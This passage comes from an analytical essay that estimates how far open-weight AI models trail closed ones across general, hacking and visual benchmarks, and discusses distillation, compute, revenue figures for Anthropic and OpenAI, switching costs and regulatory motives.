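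Six months is the better estimate of when an open model had probably matched a closed one, while four months is closer to the earliest it might have done so.

### Other general measures

Artificial Analysis' main index tends to give shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied one version of the index to 324 open models. The best of them in June 2026, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The lag had ranged from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

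Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a line through the same kind of data and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this result and repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed almost constant at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's count was 93 days.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The estimate uses tests by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months in these data, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla found that open models' task length doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However,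 Mozilla campaigns for open source, and the same sort of extrapolation failed in December.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the lag moves in cycles, in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead with a breakthrough and others then work out how it was done. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and finds that open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. They took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 in the current era of AI agents.

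Three eras are very few data points, and the measured lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Raschka puts DeepSeek R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, a span that starts at the release of OpenAI's o1-preview. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, only an updated version of R1, released that May, caught up with o1-preview, which makes the lag more than eight months rather than about four.

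### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. The seven-month figure came from long simulated attacks. AISI treats these as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and because a model that stalls may be bad at hacking or only bad at sustaining a long plan.

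In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch's method to hacking and found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The tests were different from July's, so this doesn't mean the lag had grown since then. AISI thought the gap had "broadly held" when K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published in November, matched a closed model from June.

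Two other estimates fall in the same range. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, according to The Decoder. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports a gap of five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of an open model with similar abilities. Anthropic has an interest in warning about open rivals, but its figure is no more alarming than the others.

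The lag is also fairly long in visual and spatial reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

| Test | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
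| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | Just under 5 months | Dborin |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Hacking, UK government tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, Epoch's index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
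| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

### What distorts the figures

Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, and open developers seem to do this more than closed ones. In spring 2026, open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but by eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions are not published. The private figure may be somewhat too high. OpenAI had access to problems from one of the private sets, which could have made closed models look better. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform worse than the original. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that public benchmarks understate how far open models trail.

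Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the benchmarks they had chosen. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects doubted that the Artificial Analysis index represented the true frontier. He expected open models to stay closest to closed models in coding, where developers have plenty of public data and can check answers automatically.

Unreleased models hide part of the closed companies' lead. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days between finishing its training and releasing it, and they guess that Anthropic had the model behind Fable 5 for about 114 days before release. Open developers also need time between training and release, so only the difference between the two delays should be added to the lag. That difference probably adds to the closed companies' lead, because they spend longer on safety tests.

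Every measurement also selects the best open model available. Only 23 of the 324 models that yaroslavvb tracked beat all earlier open ones. Because test scores are noisy, the top-scoring model has usually had some luck, and its score tends to overstate its ability. The same is true of the first closed model to reach each level, and the bias favors whichever side has more models in the test.

The budget for a test can matter as much as the model. Lyptus found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of hacking tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Testers usually give each model the same number of tokens, but open models' tokens are cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If testers spent the same amount on each model, some open models could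 make many more attempts, and the lag might shrink.

The lag is longer for people who want to run a model on their own computer. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

### How followers keep up

Most open-weight developers have much less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

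By a rough calculation, a company with the same algorithms as the leaders and a tenth of their compute would be about ten months behind. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and better algorithms double what a given amount of compute can achieve about every eight months, so the leaders' effective compute grows about 14-fold a year (5 × 2^1.5). To be only four to seven months behind, the company would have to get two to four times as much out of its compute in some other way.

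Matching the algorithms behind closed models is an achievement, but methods spread quickly because researchers publish papers, change employers and talk to one another. Knowing that something is possible also encourages rivals to try it, as when several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Falling costs also help developers catch up, because the same budget buys a better model each year.

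Ho doubts that copying methods gives followers much of an advantage, since the leaders can read DeepSeek's papers too. Followers also need time to train, so if a training run takes three months, a company that learns a rival's method on the day of release will be at least three months late. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights only 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, so it must already have been developing similar abilities.

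### How much does distillation explain?

Ho considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up, and estimates that it could save several times the compute.

The best evidence on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, comes from DeepSeek, which used R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. The model with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%, so there are limits to how far a developer can shrink a model this way. The savings in training compute also vary greatly by subject. Ho found that distillation could replace several times the original training compute on a test of graduate-level science, and hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test. A company that distils for particular benchmarks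 can therefore look closer to the frontier than it is.

Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

People disagree about how much of the Chinese laboratories' success distillation explains. American security agencies called it the core of six companies' strategy, while Lambert and Dean Ball thought it accounted for little of Kimi K3's performance. Lambert accepts that 100 billion tokens could noticeably improve the later stages of training, but points out that reasoning models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. A developer has to build and pay for that itself. Ho takes a middle view, that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

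That middle position fits the rough calculation above, in which followers needed savings of two to four times. But we can't tell from the calculation how much of the saving came from distillation rather than good engineering. The tighter defences that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in November 2026 might have tested this, but the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres in the same month, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate.

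### What could widen the gap

Limited computing power is the most obvious danger for labs that are behind. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Ho expected export controls and the American building boom to keep the gap from narrowing much before 2028 or 2029. He was less sure about the longer term because China may learn to make enough of its own chips. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

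AI that does AI research could increase the leaders' advantage even if their share of chips stays the same, because they can run more copies of better models. In April 2026, Ho thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. The leaders could also restrict their strongest models to selected customers, which would make distillation harder.

Open models would also fall further behind if the companies that make the best ones stopped publishing the weights. Alibaba has offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as services. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. According to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company delayed publishing the weights while it finished safety work. It had released them by late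 September. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Delays like these add weeks to the lag for anyone who needs the weights.

Some companies have also moved from closed models toward open ones. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek R1, and Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo was the best American open model at the time, but on 3 December it was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for K3.1 Pro. Without the Chinese models, the lag on Raschka's measure would have been nearly twice as long.

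## Does a technical lead protect a company's business?

A lead of three to seven months would be worth little if customers left as soon as a cheaper model caught up. So far, most of the money has stayed with closed developers. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But both cut prices and made an operating loss that quarter, and OpenAI had recently lost first place to Anthropic.

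### Revenue and losses

Anthropic had to publish its accounts because it was about to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI gave its figures only to investors, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects what several news organisations learned about them.

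| 2026 | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% | 18% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

The adjusted margins leave out some costs, such as the shares Anthropic gives its staff. With those costs included, Anthropic lost $567 million in the third quarter. OpenAI's margin of −109% means it lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in. The two companies also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records the full $100, while OpenAI records only $80 for some such sales. Anthropic's lead is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

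Fast growth is weaker evidence of a moat than it looks, because demand for AI was rising so quickly that a company could lose many customers and still grow. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's prospectus, puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means its existing customers together spent about nine times as much as before, even after subtracting those who had left. They clearly wanted the product, but the figure doesn't show what they would do if a rival offered a better one.

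Changes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales are more informative. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower summer to models that users liked less than OpenAI's. OpenAI recovered from a weak spring as demand for its newer models picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The recovery then stalled. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as in September, and its sales for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). If sales depend this much on the latest release, customers are comparing models and moving some of their spending, though both companies sell closed models.

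### Why economists expected few suppliers

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve all the customers more cheaply than several can. Training a model is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost.

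In a hypothetical example, training a model costs $10 billion, serving a customer costs $100 a year, and there are 100 million customers. A single company serving all of them breaks even by charging $200 a year. If two companies train their own models and split the customers equally, each has to charge $300. A newcomer with a tenth of the customers would have to charge $1,100.

The paper recommended that competition authorities keep the market open to challengers and stop a dominant developer from extending its power into neighbouring markets. It also recommended that regulators set standards in areas such as safety and privacy, since a company with few competitors has less reason to maintain them voluntarily. In this argument, concentration is a reason for regulation, whereas the usual accusation is that regulation causes concentration.

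The simple version of the theory leaves out how long a lead lasts. If a free model of the same quality appears after six months, the developer has only six months to charge a premium for that quality. It can still survive on a series of short leads if the revenue from each one funds the next.

### What capital buys

Very few companies can pay for the next model. According to Nolan, Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it raised more by selling shares at $83 each.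 Ingram's *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (2026) calls this the largest stock-market listing in history.

These sums would keep almost any start-up from competing at the frontier, but they have not kept followers from getting within a few months of it. The need for capital therefore protects a leading company much less from rivals that are content to follow than from those that want to lead.

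The commitments are also a risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay much of the money even if its customers use little. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, contracts bound customers to only about $10.8 billion of future business, less than one quarter's revenue. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum payment, which suggests it doesn't expect the quality of its models alone to keep them.

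### Falling prices

Anthropic still charges far more than it costs to run its models. Kahn reports that serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15% of its $16.28 billion revenue. If its product were a commodity, competition would push the price close to that cost. Anthropic spends most of the difference on developing new models, so that money isn't profit, but a company without some advantage could not charge that much.

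The premium was under pressure by the autumn. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but it would have risen by about $6 billion without price reductions and discounts. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have led to these reductions. OpenAI was one of those competitors, and Dina attributes its recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts".

The price of a given level of ability falls much faster than the price of the best model. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that matching GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 less than two years later. A developer can therefore keep charging high prices only by improving its product, and customers have begun to question whether they need the improvements. "The risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models is existential and, frankly,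 escalating," the entrepreneur Matt Rogers told Axios in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), adding that some open models were as good.

### Why pay six times as much?

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied how often people choose a closed model when a cheaper open one would do. It used May to September 2025 records from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 500 models through one connection. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models, which scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science.

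Competition among hosts explains much of the price difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, and each could undercut the others. Five sellers offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

Nagle and Yue then tested whether price and quality could explain the closed models' popularity by estimating how a model's use varied with its price, its benchmark scores and whether it was open. They estimated that an open model gets about 12% to 37% of the use of a closed model with the same price and benchmark scores (coefficients of about −2.1 to −1.0 on a logarithmic scale). This correlation does not prove that openness itself puts customers off, and some versions of the calculation gave results too uncertain to rule out that openness made no difference.

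Some customers paid more for a model that did worse on the tests. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75% on the science test and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 had far more users. Nagle and Yue looked for such cases every week and calculated that customers would have saved about 70% of their spending on OpenRouter if everyone using the worse, more expensive closed model had switched to the better open one. If the same share held across the whole market for these services, which they estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025, customers would save $24.8 billion a year.

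The $24.8 billion estimate of waste is too high. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market, and its customers may not be typical. In an interview for Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle agreed that switching can be costly at first, and the estimate does not subtract that cost. Nagle and Yue also acknowledge that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model. Public benchmarks tend to overstate how well open models perform, so some customers who seemed to be overpaying may have noticed that the closed model worked better.

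The researchers could not measure why people stayed, but they list possible reasons. Some would be good reasons for a well-informed customer:

- The closed model may be more reliable in ways that benchmarks miss.
- A company may have adapted its instructions and software to one model's habits.
- An established supplier is someone to sue if things go wrong.

Other advantages come from misunderstanding or inertia. Customers may not know that a cheaper model exists, or may think that running a Chinese model on their own servers sends data to China. Managers may choose a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for it. Advantages that depend on ignorance should shrink as customers learn, but the costs of switching could last for years.

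PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, relies heavily on switching costs. It predicts that a lead on benchmarks will lose half its value in six to 12 months, but argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is so embedded in customers' systems for testing and releasing software that they would keep it even if the model were replaced. That is plausible for large companies with strict procedures but harder to believe of all customers, since many can leave without notice and Anthropic itself won much of its business from OpenAI, the early leader.

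An essay in Interconnects gives another reason for the premium. A closed laboratory can design the model, the tools around it and the servers to work together, while the developer of an open model must make it work on many different systems. The essayist would pay $2,000 a month for current tools, but suspects that many companies are forcing agents on employees who get little from them. If so, part of today's demand could disappear without anyone switching to a competitor.

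### What newer samples add

A year later, Tunguz, a technology investor, found that open-weight models had reached 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be assigned to an open or a closed model, up from about 20% in Nagle and Yue's data. The leading open developer also kept changing. DeepSeek lost the lead to MiniMax and Moonshot, and later releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent divided the business again.

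Open models can process most of the tokens and still earn a minority of the revenue, because they charge less per token. If they still cost about 16% as much per token as closed models, as in 2025, their 69.1% share of tokens would bring in only about 26% of the revenue (0.691 × 0.16 ÷ (0.691 × 0.16 + 0.309)), leaving closed developers with about three-quarters. The actual split depends on how prices have changed since then.

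OpenRouter's data also leave out most of the market, including chatbot subscriptions, companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who run open models on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers chose a service built to make switching easy, so they probably switch more than others do. For the same reason, Nagle and Yue thought the rest of the market used open models even less.

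Surveys of businesses support this, though they are older. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed technical leaders at 150 companies in mid-2025 and found that open models handled 13% of their work. Only 11% of the companies had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet OpenAI's share of this market had fallen from 50% to 25% since the end of 2023, which can happen without many customers leaving if most new spending goes to other suppliers.

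Using several suppliers also makes it easier to shift spending gradually. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by Andreessen Horowitz, another investor in AI companies, 37% said they used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Such surveys mostly reach large companies, and the number of models a company uses does not measure how much it spends on each.

Axios cites more recent figures from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software. They show Anthropic passing OpenAI in the number of business customers in April 2026. The figures cover only purchases by Ramp's own clients, and they leave out employees who use free models. They also count a small firm the same as a bank.

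### Data, talent and distribution

A developer can use its customers' requests and corrections to improve its models, especially in programming, where it can check whether the code worked. More customers should then mean better models and still more customers. But businesses often refuse to let a supplier train on their data, and Mowshowitz mentions concern about data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's difficult summer. Distillation weakens the advantage further, because a competitor can train on a model's answers without customers of its own.

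Skilled researchers are scarce, but they can change employers and take what they know with them. Anthropic is the clearest example. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and five years later it overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue. A company can pay its researchers enough to make leaving unattractive, which gives companies with more capital another advantage.

Distribution should favour Google and Microsoft, whose products are already on most office computers or phones. Yet Anthropic, which has no search engine or operating system, earned $2.7 million on OpenRouter in one week of September 2025, compared with $831,000 for Google and $359,000 for OpenAI. The comparison is unfair to Google, because OpenRouter's customers choose from a list of models instead of using whichever one comes with their email. The figures suggest that distribution matters less to programmers who select models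 deliberately, but they provide little evidence about office workers or the general public.

Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell its models to their cloud customers, supply much of its computing power and offer models of their own. These companies could profit from demand for AI whichever laboratory leads.

### If AI does the research

The advantages so far fade or have to be paid for again with each model. Automated AI research might produce an advantage that grows. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

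A lead of a given number of months is more valuable when progress is faster. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a four-month lead amounts to nearly 5 points. If automation tripled the pace for leaders and followers alike, the same lead would amount to about 14 points, a year's gain at the present pace. Customers who would accept a model 5 points behind the best might not accept one 14 points behind. If automation sped up only the leaders, their lead in months would grow too.

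Followers could also benefit, because they can use the same kinds of tools a few months later, and an open-weight model that is good at research would make those tools available to everyone. The effect also depends on computing power, because a laboratory needs chips to test the ideas its AI researchers produce. By late 2026 the measured lag had not clearly widened, so the effect remains a possible moat and a reason for the enormous spending, but it does not yet explain any company's market position.

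### How the predictions turned out

Vipra and Korinek were right that very high fixed costs would leave few companies at the frontier. They also said the market tended toward monopoly, which has not happened yet, though they set no date. Two companies earn most of the independent laboratories' revenue, Google competes with both, and the leader has changed. The number of competitors could still shrink, because the cost of staying in front has grown so much and OpenAI, in second place, is losing money.

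Competition authorities were more concerned about partnerships than about the models. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few technology companies, and warned that those companies could restrict access to computing power or steer customers towards their own products. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder to switch cloud suppliers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners.

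Anthropic's commitments fit this concern. According to Kahn, it has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent company, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which have their own AI businesses. The authorities identified the dependence when it was much smaller, but did little about it. The British authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation.

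In a 2023 memo, Luke Sernau predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good. He was wrong about revenue over the next three years. Nagle and Yue found that people paid more for closed models even when the free model scored higher, and the company that overtook OpenAI was another closed developer. Sernau also expected small models that volunteers could improve in a day to beat giant ones, but most of the strongest open models came from companies that spent heavily on training.

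He was closer to right about technology. Open models have stayed within months of the frontier, they have driven down the price of older abilities, and by 2026 they handled most of the tokens on at least one large service. But a product that competitors can soon match can still be a good business, as long as customers value the latest version and find it troublesome to leave, and he assumed it could not. His prediction could still come true if most customers stopped caring about improvements, and the companies' fixed commitments would then make the fall in prices very painful for them.

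### Moats and motives

A company with a weak moat gains more from a law that restricts its competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed developer would charge $10 for a task if no open model could do it. If customers switch easily, a free model with hosting costs of $3 might force the price down to $4. A ban on open models would then be worth $6 a task to the developer. If customers would pay $9 to stay with the closed model, the ban would be worth only $1.

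Sernau's memo therefore made the accusation of 2023 more plausible, and the revenues of 2026 make it somewhat less so. The companies' advantages protect them well from start-ups that want to build a frontier model, but poorly from followers that sell the previous generation's abilities cheaply. A law such as SB 53, which regulates frontier developers and exempts small ones, adds little to their protection from start-ups and nothing to their protection from followers. Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models or on distillation would help them much more.

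Even those restrictions would not end the pressure on prices. OpenAI's price cuts would still have hurt Anthropic even if every open model had disappeared, and Google could cut its prices too. The laboratories would share the benefit of any restriction, so each has a reason to let the others lobby for it.

The timing of the requests does not show whether the companies wanted protection from competition either. When Altman asked for licences in 2023, OpenAI led the market but had good reason to fear cheap imitators. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. It was near the end of its best quarter so far, in which its revenue more than doubled and it made its first operating profit. A company wanting protection from competition would more naturally ask when business was bad. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had promised to spend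 hundreds of billions of dollars, so it had a lot to lose if prices fell later. It had also just built Mythos, whose hacking ability was a reason to ask for binding rules regardless of the company's finances.

The strength of a company's moat shows how much the company would gain from a legal barrier, but not whether it wants one. A weak moat also gives a company a reason to oppose rules, because customers who can leave without notice may switch to a supplier the rules do not cover.
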